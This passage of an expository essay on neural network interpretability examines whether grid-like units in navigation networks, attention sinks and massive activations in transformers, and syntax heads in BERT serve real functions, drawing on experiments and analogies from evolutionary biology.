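- Earlier papers had described a different target, in which the bump and the surround have equal amplitude, although their code used the difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, no grids formed, as the calculation for a = 1 would suggest.
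- In a dense search of related targets that the theory favoured, one run out of 1,086 did better than the difference of softmaxes. Two more runs with the same settings and different seeds did poorly.
- When the simulated place cells had several fields of various sizes, as many real ones do, the networks tracked position just as well and had no grids.

The width of the target also determined the spacing of the grid, so a researcher who chooses a width to match the brain's grid spacing can't count the match as a prediction. Almost every network had only one module.

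Units with a hexagonal pattern may well have lowered the loss in the networks that had them, and these results don't show otherwise. But that loss measured how well the network reproduced a specific set of bumps and surrounds, which describing the task as "path integration" leaves out. Researchers made a similar mistake about the network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not exactly repeat every earlier experiment. Cueva and Wei penalized their units' activity and used an optimizer that was not among the three in this search, so their square grids may be real. But if square grids depend on those details, that is more evidence that the task alone does not produce them.

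Signs of this fragility had appeared earlier, even in work that drew the opposite conclusion. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) found hexagonal patterns only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of gradients. Other settings gave four-sided grids. When the simulated place cells covered only part of the room, the network reached a very low loss without any apparent grid.

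### The reply

Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already accounted for these results and that grids were robust to the width of the target. They also released code in which plain bumps produced lattices. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered each point in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. The new evidence on width covered only 11 to 13 cm. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 8 to 20 cm with networks of the same size, grids were still highly sensitive to width. The new code used a more complex architecture and randomly switched off half of the grid-like units during training. Its lattices were square, and they vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues switched off fewer units or changed the learning rate or optimizer, although path integration remained good in every case.

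The two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. In the summary of their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues describe nonnegative activity and targets with a surround as "essential", which concedes that path integration is not sufficient. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the hexagonal grids using Sorscher and colleagues' target, and accepted that the theory identifies a necessary condition for such grids. They do not object to tuning settings as such, and they include path integration among five properties that might together be enough to produce grid cells.

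Researchers still dispute whether the extra conditions have counterparts in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington think the need for fine-tuning does not rule out the explanation, because the brain could use the right values. They consider the surround a much more serious problem, because bumps without one fit real place cells better. Nonnegative activity is easier to defend, since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), by a group that included Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, concludes that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks.

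Supporters of the trained networks also point out that these networks predict recordings from real neurons well. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this has little to do with grids. The usual test fits each recorded neuron with a weighted sum of the network's units, so a network whose units vary in more independent ways can fit a wider range of responses. Across several architectures, the networks with more varied activity predicted mouse recordings better. Other groups found the same relationship for vision and hearing. It is only a correlation, but it makes a good fit weak evidence that the network and the brain are solving the same problem.

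Most of the 11,000 networks solved the task without grids, so the task can't by itself explain why a few had them. The explanation has to include the target, the constraint on activity and sometimes the learning rate. It applies to the brain only if the brain has equivalents of these. Schaeffer and colleagues add that inferring the task from grids would be risky even if grids were common, because different loss functions can have the same solution.

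### Which problem grids solve best

One can also state a problem and work out which code solves it best, instead of training networks and looking for grids. Dorrell and Whittington did this for four versions of a problem in which the code must distinguish positions using nonnegative activity of limited total size. The versions differ in whether the code must support path integration and in how they reward separating two positions.

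The "linear" reward grows with the squared distance between the two patterns of activity, so it gives the most credit for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. The "nonlinear" version instead penalizes confusion by

e^(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance between the patterns and σ is now the distance at which they become easy to distinguish. Increasing d from σ to 2σ reduces the penalty from 0.61 to 0.14. Increasing it from 4σ to 5σ achieves almost nothing, because the penalty is already about 0.0003.

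| Reward | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | place cells | one grid module |
| Nonlinear | cells with several scattered fields | several grid modules |

These are the best codes when neurons are scarce. When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, ordinary place cells are best in all four versions.

Grid cells are not the most efficient code for position alone. A grid cell fires the same way at places one lattice step apart, and so does every other cell in its module, because they all share the same spacing and orientation. Cells with irregularly scattered firing fields avoid this ambiguity. Dorrell and Whittington argue that grids are the most efficient code that also supports path integration, and that path integration explains why the cells in a module are shifted copies of one another, which is a weakness in a code for position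 alone.

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, explain how path integration leads to shifted copies. They require each movement Δx to have its own matrix T(Δx) that updates the neural activity g correctly from any starting position x:

g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x)

Waves meet this requirement. In one dimension,

cos(k(x + Δx)) = cos(kΔx) cos(kx) − sin(kΔx) sin(kx)

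so the new value is a mixture of the old cosine and sine, in proportions that depend only on the movement. Each frequency needs both a sine and a cosine, which limits N neurons to fewer than N/2 frequencies. But keeping a neuron's activity nonnegative without much wasted constant activity takes several frequencies. The neurons can all manage this if they share the same frequencies and differ only in where their waves start, which makes them shifted copies of each other. Dorrell and colleagues support this argument with simulations, though they do not prove every step.

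Some of these constraints are better supported than others. The limits on neural activity come from biology, and behavioural evidence supports the demand for path integration. But Dorrell and colleagues chose matrices for mathematical convenience, and Dorrell and Whittington acknowledge that a separate matrix for each movement is not very plausible in a brain. The nonlinear reward was added partly because linear rewards never produced several modules, though it is also sensible, since an animal gains little from separating places it never confuses. The theory also predicted small rotations between successive modules, which matches measurements.

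### Hexagons and path integration

Path integration may not explain the hexagons, even if it explains the shifted copies. Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate questions in *The Principle of Isomorphism*. As an animal walks straight along one axis of the lattice, a module's activity eventually returns to its starting pattern. The same happens along a second axis, so the possible activity patterns form a torus. Xu and colleagues argue that path integration leads to this shape if activity is bounded and the order of movements doesn't affect the final position.

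They then built a network whose activity had to lie on a torus and trained it to preserve short distances. Hexagonal firing appeared only when the torus was of intermediate size. On a small torus the firing was diffuse, and on a large one it was closer to square. Xu and colleagues leave open why the pattern is hexagonal. Dorrell and colleagues' explanation is that their objective favours a band of frequencies and a hexagonal lattice fits the most frequencies into it. This explanation depends on the rest of their objective as well as on path integration.

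The grid units in trained networks may not perform the path integration. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies of standard recurrent networks in which units with striped firing patterns performed it, and the networks could track position without their grid units. A later analysis found that each striped unit tracks movement along one direction, and that the network builds the grid units from the striped ones because the loss rewards grids. By contrast, in the leading model of the brain's circuit, grid cells are essential to path integration. A network can therefore have units that look like grid cells but use a different mechanism to navigate.

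The theory also fits data from three dimensions poorly. Most accounts based on path integration predict that firing fields will form a densely packed lattice there too, but recordings from animals moving through three-dimensional spaces show irregularly scattered fields. The conflict would disappear if evolution shaped grid cells mainly for movement over surfaces, but that hypothesis would need its own evidence.

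## Attention sinks and massive activations

Nearly every transformer language model develops attention sinks, whereas grid-like units emerged in only a few of the networks trained to navigate. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention from later positions regardless of its meaning. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to a marker at the start of a typical prompt. The marker is the same in every prompt, so it carries no information about the text that follows.

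The first token usually has massive activations too. These are very large values in a few channels of the residual stream, and they can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. The outlier channels that Adam helps to create also have very large values, but massive activations occur at only a few tokens, mainly the first one and delimiters such as full stops.

Some researchers argue that transformers need sinks, and others call them artifacts of the architecture.

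### Why attention has to go somewhere

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head cannot ignore every position at once. If position j has the score sⱼ, its weight is

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The head then multiplies each position's "value" vector by that position's weight and adds up the results. If none of 100 positions is relevant and all have the same score, the head still writes the average of their values into the residual stream, and this average is of no use to later layers.

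A head can avoid this if one position has a value vector close to zero. When that position scores 7 higher than each of the other 99, it gets 92% of the attention and the head's output is small. The first position is convenient because it is the only one every other token can read.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head attends to the start marker, whose value vector is the smallest in the text. It therefore makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

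Barbero and colleagues also propose a more general benefit of sinks. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens could become too similar to tell apart. Sinks slow this mixing, so larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more of them. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In small models the team trained, sinks were nearly absent with training texts of 128 tokens and became more common as the texts got longer.

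Those predictions are reasonable evidence for the account. But the paper begins with a much weaker argument, that sinks "must provide an important mechanism for processing the context" because they are widespread and gradient descent produces them without anyone building them in. Gould and Lewontin objected to this kind of inference. Nearly all language models share an architecture and a type of optimizer, and either could make a useless structure widespread.

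The evidence that trained models use their sinks is better. When Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change affected the other tokens much more if the start marker had also been removed. In a small model trained with the marker always first, removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. However, this model was never trained on text without the marker, so the loss might have risen for reasons other than the missing sinks.

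In their other training runs, however, the share of heads with sinks ranged from 28% to 91%, depending on how the training data separated documents and whether the marker always came first, and the loss was 2.67 at both extremes. A model may rely heavily on its sinks, which would make them useful to that model, even though another model with about a third as many predicts equally well.

### A task that requires a sink

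*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that any softmax transformer that performs well on one simple task must have an attention sink. The task imitates what heads like the apostrophe head do. Each sequence begins with a start marker and contains one trigger token at a random position. Every token except the marker carries random numbers. The network must output the average of the non-marker tokens so far when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

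The theorem covers networks with a single attention layer. It states that as the largest error approaches zero, the attention on the marker approaches 1 at every position except the trigger, for almost all inputs. The proof is by contradiction. Let V be the matrix that turns a token into its contribution to the output.

1. The marker can read only itself, so the output at the first position is V applied to the marker. This must be close to zero.
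2. Suppose an ordinary token z gets a substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero. Ran-Milo shows that Vz must then be close to zero as well, which means that V erases z.
3. Because the tokens' contents are random, V must erase a whole range of tokens if this happens with any regularity. The range includes two tokens, z and z′, that are clearly different.
4. Now take two short sequences: the marker, z and a trigger t, and the marker, z′ and the same trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger are (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2. But V has erased everything except the trigger, so both of the network's outputs are close to multiples of Vt. One can choose z and z′ to differ in some other direction, so at least one output is wrong.

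V has to preserve ordinary tokens because the network needs them at the trigger. At every other position, the network can attend harmlessly only to the marker.

Ran-Milo also constructed a solution without a sink, using ReLU attention. This replaces each weight with max(0, sⱼ)/n, where n is the number of positions so far, not counting the marker. The weights no longer have to sum to 1. If the trigger's scores for every token except the marker are 1, and all other scores are 0, the output is exactly right at every position and the marker gets no attention. As the theory predicts, trained softmax networks put nearly all their attention on the marker at positions other than the trigger, while trained ReLU networks put almost none on it.

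For this task, the theorem establishes the optimality claim in an unusually strong form. No softmax solution without a sink does equally well, so there is no need to explain why training produced a sink instead of an equally good alternative. The theorem is less informative about larger networks. With several attention layers, it guarantees a sink in only one layer and at only one position, and one head in a trained four-layer network had no sink. It also doesn't show how many heads in a language model have to do something like this task.

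### From massive activations to sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how sinks form in the Llama and Qwen models. The process starts in one or two early feed-forward blocks, which are the layers of neurons between attention layers. In these models, a feed-forward block multiplies two linear functions of its input together. For a few channels, its output is approximately

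λ(s·h)²

where h is the input, s is a fixed direction and λ is very large. All the affected channels have nearly the same s, so they become large together.

The first token reliably points in this direction. It can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. When Sun and colleagues tried each vocabulary item as the first token, over 98% produced massive activations in all seven models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also trace massive activations to a single layer. The residual stream then carries the large values forward until blocks near the end of the network cancel them by writing equal and opposite values.

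Before each attention layer, normalization rescales the token's channels to a fixed overall size. Suppose a token has 4,096 channels, one with a value of 4,000 and the others with values of 1 or −1. Normalization multiplies them all by about 0.016, so the large channel becomes 64 and the others become 0.016 or −0.016. The variation in the small channels has almost disappeared, so the token's key is nearly the same in every text. A head can easily learn queries that match a constant key, and the token becomes a sink.

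The order in which massive activations and sinks appear across layers fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

### Each without the other

If this were the only way to make a sink, preventing massive activations would prevent sinks. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changing one component at a time. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to only 10 billion. The sink ratio is the share of heads in which one position in the first half of a 64-token text gets more than 30% of the attention on average.

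| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalization, with input normalization only on queries and keys (QK-norm) | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The extra normalization limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. It reduced the largest activation by 86%, but the sink ratio barely changed and perplexity did not get worse. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so one huge value cannot shrink the others. Networks with DynamicTanh had more sinks than the standard model, and those sinks must have formed in some other way.

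*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2 and notes that each one is absent from some other models that still have sinks. As with the shells of *Cerion*, the same result can arise in several ways, so sinks are unlikely to be merely a byproduct of massive activations.

Massive activations can also occur with few sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained models with the loss counted only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% and the largest activation rose to 38,470, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. They conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from nearby text, by letting a head ignore distant tokens. This is hard to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' finding that longer training texts lead to more sinks. But the sink ratio is measured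 on 64-token texts, and these models were not trained to predict tokens at such early positions, so their sink ratio on long texts may be higher than 13.0%.

A softmax transformer can therefore do without massive activations without increasing perplexity, so any claim that they are optimal must be limited to the standard arrangement of normalization layers. Even in that arrangement, the loss explains few of their details. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds. The three largest channels at the sink were different in every run. In the run they followed closely, the three channels that ended up largest were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

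Weight decay largely determines how big the activations get. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is now the strength of the decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. They also compared weight decay with the loss gradients on the weights behind these channels. The raw gradients were far too weak to maintain the channels against the decay, and only Adam's rescaling made them strong enough, so the optimizer is part of the reason that massive activations last.

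Massive activations may also benefit training rather than prediction. A token that many later positions attend to receives gradients from all of them. Normalization scales these gradients in inverse proportion to the token's overall size, which McClendon and colleagues confirmed by deleting large channels one at a time. They also describe an earlier experiment in which weakening the gradients by other means suppressed massive activations but left the sinks. This is good evidence that gradients are involved. But the training loss does not include the size of the gradients, so steadier training would not by itself cause gradient descent to enlarge the activations.

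### Another way to do nothing

If a sink is a way for a head to do nothing, giving heads another way to do nothing should make sinks unnecessary. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in models with 15 billion parameters by multiplying each head's output by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. A gate near zero brings the output it multiplies close to zero, wherever the head attends. The largest activation in this table is an average over layers.

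| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On the head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On the head's output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |
| On the head's output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |

The gate that never goes below 0.5 is a useful control because it changes the architecture in nearly the same way as the first gate but cannot silence a head. With this gate, the sinks remained but nearly half of the improvement in perplexity still occurred, so removing sinks cannot account for all of the improvement.

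The experiment is close to the ideal test of the origin claim because the gate provided the sink's supposed benefit in another way. Sinks mostly did not form during training. Sun and colleagues found the same in their own models. A per-channel gate that depended on the current token reduced the sink ratio to 4.5% and left perplexity at 10.0, while a gate that did not depend on the input left the ratio at 42.2%. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating reduced the largest activation in Pythia-410M from 643 to 157.

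Ran-Milo calls sinks a structural necessity, and Sun and colleagues call them an architectural artifact. These descriptions are compatible because Ran-Milo's theorem assumes softmax attention without a gate. Under that constraint, a head that must sometimes output nothing needs a sink. Adding a gate removes the constraint, and the sink disappears. Similarly, in Parker's model of dung flies, the best copulation time would be shorter if males did not have to search for mates, but the model still explains the copulation time of males that do. Sun and colleagues themselves describe sinks as a learned workaround for the lack of a gate, which explains them by their usefulness.

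Therefore, not all transformers need attention sinks, but those that use softmax and have no other way to silence a head do, at least for tasks like Ran-Milo's.

### Whether softmax would produce sinks anyway

If several tokens have suitable values, a head with nothing to contribute can spread its attention over them and produce the same output as it would by concentrating on one token. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, argue that training tends to concentrate attention even when a spread-out solution is equally good.

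They analyzed a simplified head in which both the scores and the values are trainable and only the weighted sum affects the loss. Let uᵢ measure how far the value at position i points in the direction that lowers the loss, and let ū be the average of these numbers, weighted by attention. Leaving out constant factors, gradient descent with very small steps changes the score and the value at rates proportional to

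αᵢ(uᵢ − ū) for the score, and αᵢ for the value

Suppose two positions have equal attention and their u values are 1.1 and 0.9. The average is 1.0, so the first position's score rises and the second's falls. With more attention, the first position's value improves faster, which increases its lead. Varre and colleagues proved that with a standard classification loss, one position eventually gets all the attention. The equations resemble those that biologists use for competing types, where a type spreads if its fitness is above average. Ordinary sigmoid or ReLU attention does not compare positions with an average, and Varre and colleagues did not observe the same concentration there.

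If this is how sinks arise, they result from an implicit bias and not from a lower loss.

To test the idea, Varre and colleagues used a classification task in which every token reveals the answer, so any attention pattern can solve it. A softmax network with one head still relied on so few tokens that changing a single one could easily reverse its prediction. The effect gradually disappeared as they added heads and layers. They also found that attention heads were much more concentrated in a 7-billion-parameter softmax model than in a matching sigmoid model. But the functional account predicts this too, because a sigmoid head can output almost nothing without a sink.

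The proof covers plain gradient descent and assumes that the gradient always points in the same direction, which is not generally true in a transformer. With squared error, the attention becomes only partly concentrated. The gated models also still use softmax but put very little attention on the first token, which counts against this account as the whole explanation. The training dynamics may explain why attention concentrates, but the need to silence heads seems to better explain why so much of it goes to an uninformative token.

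Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, ran a further test on models with only about a million parameters. The models had to find a value hidden among filler tokens. The first token received 31.6% of the attention when the training loss covered every position, but 4.9% when it covered only the final answer. The models found the value about equally often in both cases. Both versions used softmax and the same optimizer, so these alone did not produce the sinks. Large sinks formed when the models also had to make predictions throughout the filler, where there was often nothing useful to attend to.

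The share of attention on the first token also varied by chance. In three runs with the loss at every position, it was 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. Gating lowered the average share only to 26.1%, and Rizwan and colleagues call this test inconclusive because of the spread between runs. Their gates had an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model, so the heads were rarely silent. A gate can replace a sink only if the model learns to close it, and 1,500 training steps were apparently too few.

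Rizwan and colleagues also tried a design based on Kimi K3, which replaces most softmax layers with layers that keep a running summary of the text. Their version never learned the task, so its lower sink figures are little evidence that the design reduces sinks. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines other hybrids of this general type and finds that sink tokens coincide with the largest activations less reliably than in ordinary transformers.

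## Syntax heads in BERT and the evidence a functional claim needs

An attention sink looks useless, so researchers had to work out what function it might serve. But when a head follows grammar, for example by always attending from a verb to its object, its purpose seems so obvious that researchers feel little need to test it.

### Just-so stories

In *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay for The Gradient, Naomi Saphra calls this kind of explanation a just-so story, after children's tales such as how the leopard got his spots. The researcher finds a pattern in a network and proposes a use for it without looking at how it developed. Saphra opens with an old European belief that birds fed cuckoo chicks out of Christian hospitality. The belief fits what people can see at the nest, but they need to know the cuckoo's evolutionary history to recognize that the birds are being fooled.

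Such stories are easy to tell about a finished network because the same structure could have developed as an adaptation, a leftover or a byproduct. For example, language models tend to give similar representations to words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical tree. The models may be grouping words by grammar, or the similarity may arise only because those words often occur side by side, as "football" and "match" do in "My uncle drove me to a football match". Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more credible for some models because they learn local patterns first, and learn longer dependencies more easily when these build on short, familiar phrases.

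She nearly told a just-so story herself. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalized differently. The obvious explanation was that each run had become trapped in its cluster, but one cluster might have been an earlier stage that the slower runs had not yet left. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

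Saphra grants that watching training isn't enough for causal claims, which need interventions. She also grants that some functions are obvious without any history, as people knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before Darwin. Similarly, examining a finished network is enough to establish that a neuron is active when some property is present. Her third example, that brains are refrigerators, is a joke about an ancient theory, and it suggests that a function can seem obvious and still be wrong. The claims about networks that she says don't need a history are mostly about what a part responds to, which is easier to establish than what it is for.

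### Heads that follow grammar

Her test case comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and its heads can use the text on both sides of a word. In one standard description of grammar, nearly every word in a sentence depends on another word, called its parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests" and "nests" depends on "builds".

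Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, checked whether any of BERT's 144 heads follow these links. They treated the word a head attended to most as its prediction of the word grammatically linked to the current one. Many linked words are a typical distance apart, so they compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
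|---|---|---|
| Noun and its article | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and its object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Verb and its subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun ("football match") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations, using one head | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads are very good at one grammatical relation but, as Clark and colleagues note, no head is good at grammar in general. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019) replicated the result and found that the best heads did much better than those of a randomly initialized transformer, so training must have produced the pattern.

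In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues seemed to show that such heads matter. They added a gate to each of the 48 heads that process the source sentence in a translation model, then trained the model further with a penalty for every open gate. In English–Russian translation, removing 38 of these heads lowered the model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality on a scale of 100, by only 0.15 points. The heads that remained longest were mostly those with a recognizable role, such as attending to a neighbouring word or following a grammatical relation.

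### Why this doesn't settle the matter

Neither finding shows that BERT's syntax heads serve its grammatical ability. The attention pattern that Clark and colleagues observed could have another explanation. When BERT has to predict the hidden word "nests", the words "builds" and "ugly" are useful clues whether or not the model can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Voita and colleagues did intervene, but on a translation model, and they measured translation quality, which depends on much more than grammar. Some roles also moved between heads during pruning, as heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations too. This is decent evidence that translation benefits from tracking these relations, but we can infer little from it about what a particular head in BERT does.

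Even if removing BERT's syntax heads damaged its grammar, that would not settle whether the heads serve a function. Saphra points out in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that vestigial heads might still be entangled with other parts of the network, which would malfunction without them. Conversely, removing a head might do no harm even though the network needed it to learn its final solution, as webbing that evolved for gliding might precede a wing. Hu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a bird's song, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream regions, so it exaggerates the region's own contribution to the song.

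Newer experiments on fully trained models give mixed results. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 that attend from verbs to their subjects. Given "The flower by the bed is", the model should prefer "blooming", which suits the flower, to "made", which suits the bed. They forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, here "bed". On a scale where 1 means the model predicts as if the subject were the only noun and 0 as if the other noun were, the average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72. If these heads determined what the model treats as the subject, the score should have fallen below 0.5.

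Timkey and Linzen did the same to random sets of four other heads. By this measure, the random heads had a larger effect in 12% of simulations, so the syntax heads were not clearly special. By a second measure, which covered the model's predictions for every possible next word, the figure was 3.5%, which narrowly meets the usual 5% standard.

Other interventions have had clearer effects. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) reports that silencing the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy on tests of that phenomenon by 21% in a Gemma model and 13% in a Mistral model. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that amplifying certain heads in Pythia 1B made the model favour grammatical sentences more often. These results are compatible with Timkey and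 Linzen's, since the parts of a model that matter for grammar need not be the heads whose attention looks most grammatical.

### Twenty-five models and three training runs

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues collected other kinds of evidence. They call the specialization of BERT's heads "syntactic attention structure". To measure it, they took the best head for each grammatical relation and counted how often that head's strongest attention linked a word to its syntactic parent. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher score, so guessing would get 50%.

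They first compared 25 BERT models that differed only in their seed. Models with more syntactic attention structure did not have significantly better BLiMP scores or lower loss. The heads could still matter, because Saphra notes that different seeds may not vary the structure enough to affect behaviour. A later experiment suggests another explanation. When Chen and colleagues encouraged the structure to form, the grammatical scores jumped before it had finished developing, so perhaps the structure only needs to reach a certain threshold. If all 25 models were above that threshold, their scores would not correlate with the amount of structure even if the heads were essential.

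In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) also found no clear relationship across 32 language models. They trained probes, which are small models that try to read a sentence's grammatical tree from a network's activations. The probes' accuracy did not predict overall BLiMP scores, but it did predict scores in one of the 13 categories, which tests pronouns such as "themselves". However, the accuracy of a control probe trained on word meanings also correlated closely with scores on one narrow grammatical test, so a single correlation is weak evidence. The 32 models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is less clean than one between seeds.

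Chen and colleagues retrained BERT with three seeds and saved checkpoints during training. Around step 20,000, syntactic attention structure rose abruptly while the loss dropped steeply. BLiMP scores jumped as the structure levelled off. The rises were still abrupt when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with continuous measures, and when they tracked progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps.

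One would expect this order of events if the heads made the grammatical ability possible. But something else that formed around step 20,000 could have caused the jump, and observing more runs would not rule that out.

### Suppressing and promoting the heads

So Chen and colleagues changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here L₀ is BERT's ordinary loss, and the sum covers all grammatically linked pairs of words. For each pair, γ is the strongest attention from the first word to the second in any head, plus the strongest in the other direction. A positive λ suppresses the structure by penalizing this attention, while a negative λ promotes it. In another set of runs, the penalty applied only for the first 3,000 steps. The table gives averages over three seeds.

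| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability and left the loss higher. This is much better evidence than an ablation, because the rest of the network had all of training to adapt to the missing heads and still did not compensate for them.

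Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, which is a little too strong. The suppressed networks still scored well above 50%, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these networks eventually learned other ways to represent some of what they had missed. The late BLiMP scores for ordinary and suppressed training also have standard errors of about 5 points each, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It seems safer to say that BERT normally acquires part of its grammatical ability through these heads.

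Although the heads are useful, promoting syntactic attention beyond the level that ordinary training produces hardly changed the BLiMP scores and made the loss much worse. This is presumably because predicting a word also requires attention to words that have no grammatical link to it.

In the last row, the briefly suppressed networks had a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps. This is awkward for a simple functional explanation, because preventing such useful heads from forming should not help. Chen and colleagues explain the result as competition between two strategies. Under suppression, the loss began to fall sharply at around step 6,000, well before syntax heads normally form, apparently because the network was learning to use more distant context. They suggest that the heads are a simple early solution that interferes with this strategy.

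The result is less damaging to the functional claim than it first appears. After the brief penalty ended, the heads formed anyway, sooner and more sharply than usual, so the experiment changed when they appeared but did not remove them. The advantage was also small and had disappeared by 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues chose a 3,000-step penalty because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps among the durations they tried, and this choice made finding an advantage at that point more likely.

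Ending the penalty around step 6,000, in the middle of the alternative transition, produced the worst networks. When the penalty lasted much longer, syntactic attention never rose sharply, even once the networks were training on the ordinary loss. So whether the ordinary loss leads to syntax heads depends partly on what the network has already learned.

### The grid of evidence

Saphra classifies evidence of this kind by whether it is observational, correlational or causal, and by whether it concerns the finished network or its development. She follows the example of research on the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose eggs have patterns unique to each female. European naturalists first assumed the patterns were camouflage. Charles Swynnerton proposed that they let a bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in prinia nests.

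Several kinds of later evidence supported Swynnerton. The species that parasites favour lay eggs with more individual markings than those of other birds. Eggs are more elaborate on continents where brood parasites have existed for longer, and Saphra compares each continent to a checkpoint. When a host species spreads to an island without parasites, its eggs gradually lose their markings, which is a natural experiment on development.

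For syntax heads, the grid looks like this:

| Evidence | Finished network | Across training |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Some BERT heads follow grammatical relations | The heads form near step 20,000, then grammatical scores jump |
| Correlational | No correlation across 25 seeds | Not tested: do runs whose heads form earlier also learn grammar earlier? |
| Causal | Pruning a translation model spares its syntactic heads until late | Suppressing the structure lowers grammatical scores |

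*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) provides an example of the untested kind of evidence for a different question. Early in training, a language model's predictions match human reading times increasingly well, but later the match often gets worse. For three of the four collections of reading times, the match peaked at about the time that specialized heads emerged, across models of several sizes trained with different batch sizes.

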